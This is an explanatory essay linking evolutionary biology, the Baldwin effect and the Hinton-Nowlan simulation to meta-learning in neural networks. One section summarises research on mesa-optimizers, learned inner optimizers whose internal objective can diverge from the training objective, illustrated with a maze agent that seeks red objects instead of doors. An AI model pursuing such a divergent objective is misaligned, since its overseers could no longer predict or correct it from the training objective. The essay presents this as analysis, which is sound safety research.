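None of this requires acquired characteristics to be inherited. A peahen's eggs carry the same genes whatever she learns about tails, but her experience affects which males have offspring. Baldwin's account of the thumb grip had the same structure. Mayr could therefore be right that acquired characteristics are not inherited and still be wrong to leave development out of evolutionary explanations.

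Laland and colleagues propose that biologists treat reciprocal causation as the normal case, and one-way causation as a special case in which the feedback is negligible. The peacock example shows that such feedback is possible and probably important in sexual selection, but not how common or important it is elsewhere.

Dickins and Barton (2012) replied in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*. Dickins had co-written one of the papers that Laland and colleagues criticised. He and Barton argued that the critics rely on the distinction they reject, and that standard theory already accounted for the phenomena they describe.

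The passage on peacocks supports the charge that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction. It calls female preference the "ultimate explanation" of the tail and says that it is "proximately manifest" in the choices of peahens. The argument would be hard to follow without these terms. But relying on the distinction would be a contradiction only if they wanted to abolish it, and they didn't. In *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012) say that it "retains explanatory value today". They object to using it as a reason to exclude development. Their original paper invited the misunderstanding, though, by asking in its title whether the dichotomy was still useful and ending with a call for a new conception of causation.

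The objection that none of this is new is stronger. Biologists had long studied sexual selection and coevolution, and Laland and colleagues agree that standard models of these processes include feedback. They reply that most of these models track genes or population numbers and leave out how individuals develop. For example, a model might track genes for preferring long tails without allowing a peahen's upbringing to change her preference. Whether that omission matters depends on how much upbringing changes the outcome, which biologists would have to measure species by species.

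Rama instead objects that reciprocal causation still mixes up two kinds of explanation, because it treats development and evolution as two interacting forces. He warns against two opposite mistakes. The "phylogeny fallacy" uses evolution to explain how a trait develops, as when someone calls a behaviour innate and thinks this explains how it forms in the individual. The "ontogeny fallacy" uses development in place of an evolutionary explanation.

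Rama's solution is that all causes act on individuals. Particular peahens choose particular males, and the spread of longer tails is a statistical result of many such choices. On this view every cause is proximate, including reciprocal causation. This is a more radical revision than the one Laland and colleagues propose, since it no longer counts ultimate causes as causes. Yet it still separates the question of how a population changed from the question of how any one bird developed.

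### Buttons on a jukebox

The dispute affects the study of human culture. Some researchers explain large-scale cooperation between humans partly by imitation, teaching and the punishment of cheats. Laland and colleagues report that critics accuse these researchers of explaining only how cooperation spreads, when the question is why natural selection favoured people who cooperate. The researchers answer that imitation and punishment change which behaviour is advantageous, and so alter the selection on people's genes.

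A similar argument concerns language. In 2011, Michael Dunn and colleagues used a family tree of languages to conclude that cultural evolution was the main influence on word order. Other researchers, including Dickins, objected to this kind of explanation because, they said, cultural transmission is a proximate mechanism. They thought an ultimate explanation would have to show how speaking a certain way affected the reproductive success of speakers or their relatives.

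According to Laland and colleagues, many evolutionary psychologists think of culture as pressing buttons on a jukebox. The environment selects which record plays, but natural selection has already made all the records. If this is right, learning fits into Mayr's scheme as an open program with a limited set of options. Researchers who study cultural evolution think instead that people accumulate knowledge that their genes never contained. For example, inventors arrived at the electric motor through a long series of refinements to earlier technology, and differences in reproductive success did not produce those refinements.

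According to Laland and colleagues, culture is best regarded as a proximate mechanism if genes largely determine what people learn. If genes place only loose limits on it, they argue, culture is a historical process in its own right and provides a second kind of ultimate explanation. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the result the slower process, here genetic evolution, had already specified, and not on how fast people learn or whether they do so within a life. Brown and colleagues left much the same question open about the examples in GPT-3's prompts.

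## The Hinton–Nowlan model, from 1987

The disputes about culture depend on how much of an outcome the genes already specify. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, the computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated a population in which that amount could itself evolve. As far as they knew, nobody had simulated the Baldwin effect before. Each individual inherits some settings and searches for the rest by trial and error, but what it finds doesn't change its genes.

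### Twenty switches

Each individual has a tiny neural network with 20 possible connections, and a gene for each connection. A gene has one of three forms: 1 puts the connection in, 0 leaves it out, and ? makes it a switch that the individual can open or close during its life. Only one pattern of connections is useful. The results don't depend on which pattern this is, so later accounts take it to be the one with all 20 connections, which makes 1 the right form of every gene and 0 the wrong one.

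There are 1,000 individuals. At the start, each gene has a 1/4 chance of being 1, a 1/4 chance of being 0 and a 1/2 chance of being undecided (?). An individual gets up to 1,000 trials, and on each it sets all its switches at random. If it hits on the good network, it stops and keeps those settings. Its fitness is

fitness = 1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of trials it has left. An individual born with twenty 1s scores 20, one that succeeds on its 400th trial scores 12.4, and one that never succeeds scores 1.

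To make each member of the next generation, the program draws two parents, with chances proportional to their fitness. It cuts both strings of genes at the same random point, then joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. There is no mutation. If a parent had a ? and found the right setting for that switch, its child can inherit the ? but not the setting.

### How a spike becomes a slope

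If nobody can learn and each gene is 0 or 1 with equal probability, one individual in 2^20 (1,048,576) has the good network, so a population of 1,000 would produce one about once in a thousand generations. Everyone else scores 1, even individuals with 19 right genes, so selection has no differences in score to act on until the whole combination appears. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack.

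With learning, a single wrong gene still rules out success, because no switch can correct it. The chance of having no wrong gene is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, so the first generation contains about three individuals that could succeed. Their prospects depend on how many undecided genes they have. With q of them, each trial succeeds with probability 1/2^q, and the chance of succeeding within 1,000 trials is

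1 − (1 − 1/2^q)^1000

The table gives this chance for individuals with no wrong genes. The average fitnesses come from Harvey's *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (1993).

| Undecided genes | Chance on each trial | Chance within 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Born with the good network | – | 20.00 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | Almost 100% | 19.96 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | Almost 100% | 19.39 |
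| 8 | 1 in 256 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 22% | 3.14 |
| 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 6% | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |

If the switches did nothing, fitness would be 20 in the top row and 1 in all the others. Learning turns this spike into a slope. An individual with nine undecided genes has an average fitness of 11.65, so it can expect almost 50% more offspring than one with ten. The slope is steep only in the middle, because almost no individuals with more than 14 undecided genes succeed, and almost all with fewer than five succeed quickly.

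The learning is very crude, since an individual's last guess is no better informed than its first. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, an early follow-up, describes the method as "stochastic search and not learning per se". Averaged over the starting population, a single trial has the same 1 in 2^20 chance of success as a newborn non-learner, but learners get a thousand times as many attempts. Adding up the chances for every possible number of undecided genes gives an average of 0.56 successful learners in the first generation, or roughly one every two generations, compared with one every thousand without learning. Hinton and Nowlan therefore argued that a learning trial can be almost as helpful to evolution as a whole new organism, which takes much more time and energy to produce.

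### Why some genes stayed undecided

Hinton and Nowlan's population learned the good network, while their version without learning never found it. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the wrong genes had vanished by about generation 20, leaving roughly 55% of genes right and 45% undecided. *How to Shift Bias* puts the average fitness after 50 generations at about 11.6, compared with an expected 1 without learning.

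Hinton and Nowlan noticed that the undecided genes persisted, and explained that a few trials are almost always enough to set the last few switches. The table supports this explanation, since an individual with one undecided gene loses only 0.2% of its fitness.

Harvey found that weak selection was only part of the explanation. He marked the genes of the first highly successful individual and traced them through later generations. Within ten generations, typically half or more of the population's genes came from that individual. Its undecided genes spread along with its right ones, which biologists call hitch-hiking. By then most individuals learned quickly, and the frequency of each undecided gene changed by chance, a process called genetic drift. Once every individual has a ? at the same place, breeding cannot bring back the 1. This had happened for at least one gene in 19 of Harvey's 20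 runs after 500 generations. But his populations ended with only 6% to 20% of their genes undecided, and he could not account for the 45% in the original graph. He suggested that the program had a quirk, or that the graph was drawn by hand as a rough indication.

Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that, because the question marks persisted, the simulation showed only that selection favours learning. To show that a learned trait becomes innate, it would also have had to eliminate the undecided genes. Fontanari and Santos ran the model many thousands of times, each time until the good network had become innate or could no longer become so. It became innate in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations.

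In those runs, no undecided genes are left at the end. A biologist who examined the final population would find 20 inborn connections and no sign that any ancestor had guessed. The biologist could predict how the animals behave from the genes alone, so the genes screen off the history. But an etiological explanation of those genes would have to include the guessing, because it determined which ancestors had the most offspring.

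### Whether learning speeds evolution up

Hinton and Nowlan thought non-learners would fail even if a perfect individual appeared, because mating would break up its combination of genes. They claimed it would have fewer than one perfect child on average, but Santos and colleagues showed that this is wrong. When a perfect individual mates with one whose genes are random, half of them right, the child is perfect half the time if the mate supplies one gene, a quarter of the time if it supplies two, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible cuts, the chance is about 1 in 19. But a perfect individual's fitness of 20 gives it about 20 matings for every one that an ordinary individual gets, so it averages slightly more than one perfect child from the matings in which it supplies the first part of the string. Including those in which it supplies the second part, it averages about two, so the combination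 spreads rapidly once it exists.

They checked this with 1,000 non-learners whose genes were half right and half wrong at the start. The good network took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. In a larger set of runs without that time limit, it took over in 17.2%, after an average of 174 generations. Learners did no better in the 2017 paper, at 16.7%, and took more than ten times as long to reach an innate network.

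However, the learners started with only a quarter of their genes right. When Fontanari and Santos gave non-learners the same starting genes, so that the undecided ones were useless, they estimated the chance of success at about 1 in 11 million. Learning therefore makes success almost two million times more likely or no more likely, depending on what replaces the undecided genes in the comparison, and neither choice is obviously right. Learning does matter most when the right variants are rare. It improves the odds by an estimated 24 orders of magnitude if a tenth of the genes start out right and another tenth wrong, but lowers them if few genes are undecided and nearly half of all genes are right.

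Santos and colleagues also counted attempts. A thousand learners with a thousand trials each make a million attempts per generation, about as many as there are combinations to search. A population of 100,000 non-learners took an average of 28 generations to make the network innate, about as long as Hinton and Nowlan's learners needed to find it by learning. By this count, one new organism is worth about ten learning trials. Learning would still be more efficient if a trial takes much less than a tenth of the resources needed to produce an organism, which is plausible for many animals but is an assumption of the model.

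The critics' later work disagrees with their earlier claim that Hinton and Nowlan chose convenient numbers. Individuals start with ten undecided genes on average, which allows 1,024 combinations, and they get 1,000 trials. Santos and colleagues thought this match was essential, because with 30 genes and still only 1,000 trials, a population of any size would need over a thousand generations. Fontanari and Santos later found that 1,000 trials were far too many for making the network innate, and that the best number for 20 genes was about 2^8, or 256. With more trials, learning is so easy that an innate network has little advantage.

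### When learning slows evolution down

The same mechanism can therefore delay the last step of the Baldwin effect. Mayr pointed out in 1970, in a passage Lambert quotes in *Baldwin Effect*, that high plasticity may reduce selection on the genes. Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, objects that models in which plasticity speeds up evolution rely on an extreme case, where one outcome is best and all others are equally bad. *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014) describes a simulation similar to Hinton and Nowlan's in which learned traits became innate, but learning also hid genetic differences from selection.

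*What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* (Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths, 2020) summarises the later theory that plasticity makes a useful trait appear sooner but slows its genetic fixation. This fits the simulations above, in which learners had the good network within tens of generations, but it took about two thousand to become innate, if it did at all.

Morgan and his colleagues also asked which parts of a trait become innate. They simulated organisms with ten traits, each either fixed by a gene or acquired with some probability during life. Selection was more likely to fix traits that were hard to acquire, important to fitness or necessary for other traits. When traits were easier to acquire because others already had them, genetic change slowed and sometimes reversed. In terms of the jukebox argument, genes need not supply a record that individuals can easily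 get from each other.

Learning can also change what evolves. In *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017) simulated foragers living through alternating seasons with two kinds of food. Each forager inherited an aptitude that favoured one food at the expense of the other. Foragers that couldn't learn evolved into two groups of specialists, while those that could learn evolved an intermediate aptitude, from which they could adapt to either season. In the paper's mathematical model, this happens only if the speed of learning roughly matches the length of the seasons.

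### The artificial target

The haystack may be unrealistic. Fontanari and Santos think structures that are useless until complete are unlikely to exist in nature, because complex organs evolved from simpler ones that were already useful. Hinton and Nowlan had anticipated this objection. They concluded that their effect was of little interest to biologists who believe evolution usually has hills to climb anyway. But they added that evolution's success doesn't prove the hills would exist without learning, which may have helped create them.

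The model also makes learning easier than it is for a real animal. An individual that guesses wrongly 1,000 times is no worse off than one that could never have succeeded, whereas a real animal would have spent energy and perhaps been eaten. The model's individuals also recognise the good network as soon as they find it, an ability that Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged has to evolve first.

The basic argument holds despite these objections. A trait that an individual acquires and never passes on can change which genes spread, because it gives value to a partial solution that would otherwise be worthless. Cooperation can do the same. In Houghton's variant nobody learns, but individuals form random groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for every gene, at least one member has the right form. The average number of right genes rises quickly to 16 out of 20 and then much more slowly, because a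 group of individuals with 16 each already succeeds 97% of the time. Cooperation, like learning, first creates selection for the right genes and then weakens it.

### Selection on networks that learn

Later researchers replaced the guessing with real learning in neural networks. According to Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, studies still disagree about whether learning speeds up evolution or slows it down, and most use simple tasks and ignore how much computation they use. In Pagliuca's own experiments, which counted every step, learning combined with evolution found better solutions than evolution alone on two standard problems, designing a logic circuit and balancing two poles on a cart. But offspring inherited the improvements their parents had learned, so the method is Lamarckian and doesn't test the Baldwin effect.

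A simulation in which offspring don't inherit learned changes does not necessarily demonstrate the Baldwin effect. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) compares networks in which selection changes some layers and learning changes others, and warns that this division is not in itself a Baldwin effect.

Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, applied selection to chess players. In each player, a fixed network proposes moves and eight small evolved networks adjust its move preferences. During a game, connections that were active when things went well grow stronger, but offspring inherit only the original weights. Resendez Prado ran evolution ten times with this learning and ten times without, for 50 generations, and measured how often each player chose the fixed network's top move. Early on, the runs with learning resembled one another more than the runs without it did. From generation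 34 they differed more, and by the end their variance was 2.36 times that of the runs without learning. With only ten runs per group, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 0.78 to 6.35, which includes 1, or no difference. Resendez Prado does not claim to show a full Baldwin effect, which would require following the genes for hundreds of generations.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) comes closer to the 1987 design. In this preprint, which eLife published with its reviews in August 2026, networks inherit their starting weights. Each network trains briefly by gradient descent, and its performance afterwards determines its fitness. The next generation inherits the best networks' weights from before training, with random noise added.

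One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. In every generation, each network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). A network with random starting weights needed 1,597 epochs on average to reach the target level, while one with weights from generation 4,000 needed 148. Yet the networks' performance during evolution never improved in 4,000 generations. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, evolved networks kept the pole up for about five steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than untrained ones. The networks had evolved to learn faster without acquiring the equivalent of an instinct, whereas in Hinton and Nowlan's model selection made learning faster by making some of the answer innate.

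At 100 networks per generation, evolution used 40 million epochs of training to save about 1,450 epochs. That could be worthwhile for a species with countless descendants, but not for someone who wants one trained network. Repeated tests of the evolved weights all took exactly 148 epochs, which suggests that the tests all started from a single evolved network rather than several independent ones.

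eLife's editors called the study useful and its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked how much selection had contributed, and proposed a comparison with networks that simply alternate between a little training and a little noise. Another suspected that evolution had pushed the network's internal representations of all the items apart, which would give gradient descent an easier problem. This would fit an odd feature of the results. Ordinary networks learned to tell plants from animals before they learned to tell birds from fish, but the evolved ones separated all the categories at once. The second reviewer also pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan's individuals had already inherited a starting point for learning, and that other researchers had since used gradient descent to find such starting points.

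## Networks that learn how to learn, from 1987

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, evolution changed what individuals started with, but every individual learned in the same way, by guessing. The same year, in his diploma thesis at Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a machine should also improve its way of learning. He argued that a system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. He did not want to "stop at the first meta-level", because improving strategies is itself a problem whose strategies can also be improved.

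Schmidhuber planned to apply initial strategies to themselves under a kind of evolutionary pressure. In one version, as he later described it (Schmidhuber, 2017), genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, worked on itself. He admitted that the thesis's results showed no concrete case of self-reference, and thought one would take far more computing power than he had.

Researchers call this approach meta-learning. An outer learning process, the outer loop, shapes a faster inner one, the inner loop.

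### A network that learned quadratic functions

Early meta-learning systems were small because they relied on evolutionary search, which is slow when there are many weights to set. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used gradient descent for the outer loop instead. Their inner learner was a recurrent network with 5,373 weights. At each step it received two numbers and had to output the value of an unknown quadratic function of them. It received each correct answer one step late, so that it couldn't copy the answer as its output.

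The outer loop adjusted the weights over 25,000 passes through examples of 128 functions. After this training, the network needed only about 35 examples to approximate a new quadratic function. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues point out in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) that a network trained this way can go on learning new tasks with its weights held constant, because the learning takes place in its activations. The quadratic-function network was therefore learning in context 19 years before GPT-3, though only for one narrow family of tasks. It also shows that recurrent networks can learn in context, even though those of Chan and colleagues did not do so on handwritten characters.

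Hochreiter and colleagues add in a footnote that one generally can't separate the learned model from the algorithm that learns it. The same activations store what the network has learned about the current function and carry out the learning.

### The two loops as equations

Let s be whatever the inner loop changes, d the data it receives, and φ the parameters that determine how s changes or where it starts. The inner loop takes T steps on a task, and each step follows the rule

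s_{t+1} = U(s_t, d_t; φ)

The outer loop then adjusts φ to reduce the inner loop's accumulated loss, where ℓ is the loss (a measure of error) after each step:

φ′ = φ − β ∇_φ [ℓ(s_1) + ℓ(s_2) + … + ℓ(s_T)]

Here β is the size of the outer step. In practice, the outer loop averages the bracket over many tasks.

An example with one weight shows how the steps add up. Suppose that the weight w starts at 0 and should be 1, and that the loss is half the squared distance between them. The inner rule moves w by a fraction φ of the remaining distance:

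w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(1 − w_t)

With φ at 0.1, three inner steps take w from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and the three losses add up to 1.00. The slope of this total with respect to φ is −4.13, so an outer step with β = 0.1 raises φ to 0.513. Three inner steps from w = 0 now take w to 0.513, 0.763 and 0.884, and the losses add up to 0.15. An outer loop that took 100 steps and averaged over ten tasks each time would use 3,000 inner steps, while a new task would still take three.

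Adding up the losses rewards fast learning, since every early mistake counts. With more examples per function, the first few errors make less difference to the total. Hochreiter and colleagues found that with 64 examples per function, their network learned a simpler kind of function in about 10 examples, while with 1,000 it took about 50 but ended up more accurate.

### Optimizers, agents and starting weights

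The inner loop can also train another network. An optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes in the weights, and people normally write it by hand. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the handwritten rule with a small recurrent network. For each weight of the network being trained, this learned optimizer receives the slope and outputs a change. It keeps separate activations for each weight, so it can take earlier slopes into account.

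The learned optimizer was trained to train a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it reduced the loss faster than four standard optimizers with tuned step sizes. It was still faster when the digit network had twice as many units or a second layer. But it no longer worked when the function that each unit applies to its input was changed from a sigmoid (a smooth curve) to a ReLU (a bent line).

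Wang and colleagues extended Hochreiter's method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards rather than correct answers. Their agent played pairs of slot machines. Each machine paid out with its own unknown probability, and the agent had 100 plays before it faced a new pair. It received its last choice and the resulting reward as input. After training the agent on 20,000 pairs, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on 300 new pairs. It did better than two standard hand-designed methods and worse than a third, which is optimal for this problem. An agent trained without the reward input did no better than chance.

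Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built a very similar system and tested it with up to 50 machines. Over 500 plays with 50 machines, their agent earned 438.9 on average, compared with 463.7 for the best hand-designed method. They then trained a network of the same design to imitate that method, and the network did as well as the method. The design could therefore support a better learning algorithm than the one the outer loop had found. Studying the agent's parts would show how it chooses machines, but explaining why it doesn't choose better requires looking at its training.

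Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, left the inner rule alone. In their method, MAML, the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, and the outer loop changes only the weights it starts from. For one inner step, the starting weights w₀ become

w′ = w₀ − α ∇ℓ(w₀)

on each task, and the outer loop then moves w₀ to reduce the loss at w′. It ignores the loss along the way. MAML thus finds by gradient descent the kind of starting weights that Midler and Vazquez later produced by selection.

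| System | What the inner loop changes | What the outer loop changes | Rule that runs the outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochreiter and colleagues | Activations | Weights | Gradient descent |
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Weights of the network in training | Weights of the optimizer | ADAM, a form of gradient descent |
| Wang and colleagues | Activations | Weights | Advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method |
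| Duan and colleagues | Activations | Weights | TRPO, another reinforcement learning method |
| Finn and colleagues | Weights | Starting weights | Gradient descent |

When the inner loop changes activations, both loops run in the same network and differ only in their timing. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in RL² the weights change once every several episodes, while the activations adapt throughout. A language model has the same arrangement, except that nobody divided its training text into tasks. This arrangement doesn't determine which algorithm the activations carry out, but since 2022 researchers have found signs of gradient descent inside some transformers.

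### Baldwin's outer loop

Natural selection can also serve as the outer loop. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) evolved networks to fit a sine wave from ten points. Each network's genotype set its starting weights. During its life, the network trained on 25 waves, returning to its starting weights before each one. It took five steps of gradient descent on each wave, and its fitness depended on its error at ten other points. The next generation inherited the starting weights with some changes, but nothing the network had learned.

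In one version, each generation had 25 genotypes and took 3,125 inner steps. After 20,000 generations, or 62.5 million inner steps, a network could fit a new wave in five steps. The results were comparable to MAML's. Before any learning, the evolved network already produced a sine wave, but not the right one, which it couldn't have inherited because each life brought different waves. A network that didn't learn could at best have evolved the average wave. Hinton and Nowlan's target never changed, so selection in their model could eventually make learning unnecessary.

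Fernando and colleagues also compared Baldwinian with Lamarckian inheritance, using a simulated cheetah. In one task, it had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. The Baldwinian cheetahs learned to do both, while the Lamarckian ones inherited what their parents had learned and got stuck running backwards. In another task, the target speed rose slightly with each episode, and the Lamarckian cheetahs did better because what they had just learned was a good starting point. The researchers concluded that Baldwinian inheritance is better when tasks vary widely or change quickly. If so, Mayr's rule that nothing acquired is inherited can describe an advantage as well as a limitation.

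The evidence for this is thin. The running-direction result comes from five runs, two of them Lamarckian. The Lamarckian cheetahs also kept their learned weights between episodes within a life, while the Baldwinian ones started over each episode, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inheritance.

### Fitness as a sum over childhood

Grimmer (2026), in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a closer connection mathematically. He imagines young birds that must identify N predators, one after another. A bird that fails to identify one has a chance ε of dying. If f_n is the bird's chance of failing task n, its chance of surviving childhood is

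F = (1 − εf_0)(1 − εf_1) … (1 − εf_{N−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log F = log(1 − εf_0) + log(1 − εf_1) + … + log(1 − εf_{N−1})

Each term measures how well the bird does at one point in its learning. The sum has the same form as the objective of MAML++, a later version of MAML that adds up performance over the whole inner loop instead of measuring it only at the end.

Suppose that ε is 10% and there are three predators. A fast learner's chance of failure is 80% with the first predator, 40% with the second and 20% with the third, while a slow learner's is 80%, 80% and 20%. The fast learner has an 87% chance of surviving all three and the slow learner 83%. They end up equally competent, so they would score the same on MAML's original objective.

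The equality depends on several assumptions:

- Every failure is equally dangerous, and whether one is fatal doesn't depend on the others.
- Survivors reproduce once, at the end of childhood, and all have the same expected number of offspring.
- All the birds in a generation face the same predators in the same order.
- What a bird learns depends on the correct answer and not on what it guessed.

The last assumption rules out the trial and error in Hinton and Nowlan's model. Grimmer relaxes the second assumption. If birds can reproduce after every task, early failures matter more than late ones because they put more future offspring at risk, so the objective becomes a weighted sum.

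The equality also holds partly by definition, because MAML++ adds up whatever performance measure the programmer chooses, and Grimmer chooses the logarithm of the chance of surviving a task. Still, the derivation explains precisely why danger during learning favours fast learners.

Grimmer also shows that selection can act like the outer loop's gradient steps. If φ_g is the average genotype of a lineage in generation g, and σ² the genetic variance, then

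φ_{g+1} = φ_g + σ² ∇ log F(φ_g) + noise

The variance acts as a step size, so a more varied population evolves faster. This assumes asexual reproduction, genes that take continuous values, random mutations of the same size in every direction, and little variation within the lineage. These are strong assumptions for real birds, but under them, evolution and MAML++ are instances of the same pair of equations.

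### Learned rules since 2022

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their optimizer on one small problem at a time. In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues trained one on many kinds of network, aiming for an optimizer that people could use without adjusting any settings. On more than 14% of their test tasks, it was over 16 times faster than ADAM with a tuned step size. Its training took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 333 years on one of Google's AI chips. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, reports that users do have to tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will last, and that it was no faster than competing optimizers on a standard set of benchmarks.

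Learned rules have done better in reinforcement learning. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind, trained a large population of agents in different video games. The agents all learned by one shared rule, itself a neural network that started with random weights. The outer loop measured how well the agents did and adjusted the rule. Disco57, the version discovered using 57 Atari games, outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on those games, according to *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a set of notes on the paper. It also trained agents successfully in games that were not used to discover it, which is better evidence that the rule is general. A second version, discovered using 103 environments, was stronger still.

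Under this rule, agents learn to make predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Oh and colleagues had to investigate afterwards what the predictions meant, and found that some anticipated large rewards. The inventor of a hand-written rule can usually explain how it works, but these researchers had to find that out even though they knew exactly how their rule had come about.

More recent methods may make this easier. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of finding such rules. In one of them, a language model proposes the rules as code, which people can read.

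### Where the explanation stops

The outer loop explains where an inner rule came from, but the outer loop has its own rule, which also needs explaining. A third loop could explain that rule, though one can still ask where the outermost loop came from, however many there are. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes a three-loop system in which evolution shapes the rule that trains a network that learns. Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from Google, treats a model and its optimizer as a series of loops running at different speeds.

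Philosophers call a regress vicious if no step explains anything until all the later steps are in place. Most family histories aren't vicious in this sense, because each step is informative by itself. We learn something from being told that a hen came from an egg that another hen laid, even if we know nothing about earlier hens.

The regress of loops passes the same test. Andrychowicz's optimizer failed on networks with ReLUs, probably because the outer loop had trained it only on networks with sigmoids. This explanation suggests training the optimizer on both. The explanation would be just as good if another loop, rather than people, had produced ADAM, which ran the outer loop.

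The regress is also short in practice, because people wrote every rule in the last column of the table. Their ability to write them came from education and evolution, but natural selection didn't need an earlier learning rule to get started. It needs only things that reproduce, differ and pass on their differences. In Grimmer's model, these conditions are enough for a lineage to climb the slope of log-fitness without anyone calculating it.

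The outermost rule may matter less as more loops are added. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, used gradient descent to adjust the step size of gradient descent, then to adjust the step size of that adjustment, and so on. The more levels they added, the less performance depended on the numbers they chose for the top level. But a person still has to decide what the whole system should minimise.

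Self-modifying systems are the hard case, because they need not have a separate outer loop. Schmidhuber's design for a Gödel machine, which he describes in *Ultimate Cognition a la Godel*, can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the change would be useful. Let R_k be the program after k rewrites and e_k its experience since the last one. Then

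R_{k+1} = R_k(R_k, e_k)

The program appears twice on the right because it both makes the change and undergoes it. In MAML, ordinary gradient descent stays the same, whereas a Gödel machine may have no fixed part.

Its regress still ends, because each version came from the one before and people wrote R_0. Someone who knows the training problems and the outer rule can predict a good deal about a learned optimizer. But after thousands of rewrites, someone who knows R_0 might be able to infer almost nothing about the current program without a record of everything in between, and quite different starting programs might have led to the same result. Predicting what the system will do would require only the current program, but explaining why it runs this program and not another would require the record.

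Designers can avoid this by keeping part of the system fixed. Schmidhuber's 2017 slides describe self-modifying code inside a framework that retains only useful changes and so serves as an outer loop. Designers also have a practical reason to limit self-modification. According to Andrychowicz and colleagues, networks that can change their own weights are the most general approach to meta-learning, but their learning rules are very difficult to train.

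### An inner process with a different objective

An outer loop selects inner processes by their results, and quite different processes can produce the same results in training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examine the case where the inner process is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. They call the training process the base optimizer, and a trained network that performs such a search a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". They are concerned that the mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training.

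Suppose people train an agent to find the door in a maze, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent that looks for doors earns the same rewards as one that looks for red things, so people can't tell the two apart from that alone. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the first would go to the door and the second to the objects.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training is over, the agent's actions depend on the trained network and no longer on the training objective. The objective still helps explain how the network came to be, but predictions based on it about the agent's behaviour in the new maze could be wrong. They compare this to humans, who evolved under selection for reproduction but sometimes decide not to have children. They offer this only as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

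In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that Wang's and Duan's agents came closer to mesa-optimization than any other existing research. These agents clearly learn from reward, but their scores don't establish that they search for anything. The maze agent is hypothetical, and even a real one might head for red objects out of habit, without representing any objective internally. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, so finding out would require examining the network's internals to identify the algorithm it runs.

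## Induction heads and their formation in training, from 2022

Identifying the algorithm that a large network runs is hard, but researchers have done it for some small parts of transformers. One of these is the induction head, which finds the last time the current token appeared and copies the token that followed it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described it in very small transformers in 2021. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They also found that these heads form abruptly, early in training. Others have since run experiments on both how the heads work and how they form, so the two kinds of explanation can be compared for a single mechanism.

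### How the circuit works

Suppose a transformer receives the tokens "plum seven kite plum". Knowing ordinary English doesn't help predict the next token, but "seven" followed "plum" earlier in the sequence. A circuit of two attention heads in different layers can use this pattern to predict "seven".

The first head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there forward. Each position then holds information about both its own token and the previous one.

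| Position | Token | Mark from the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | – |
| 2 | seven | plum |
| 3 | kite | seven |
| 4 | plum | kite |

The second head, the induction head, makes its keys from the marks and its query from the current token. At position 4 the query is "plum", which matches the mark at position 2, so the head attends to position 2. It copies the token there, which raises the probability that "seven" comes next.

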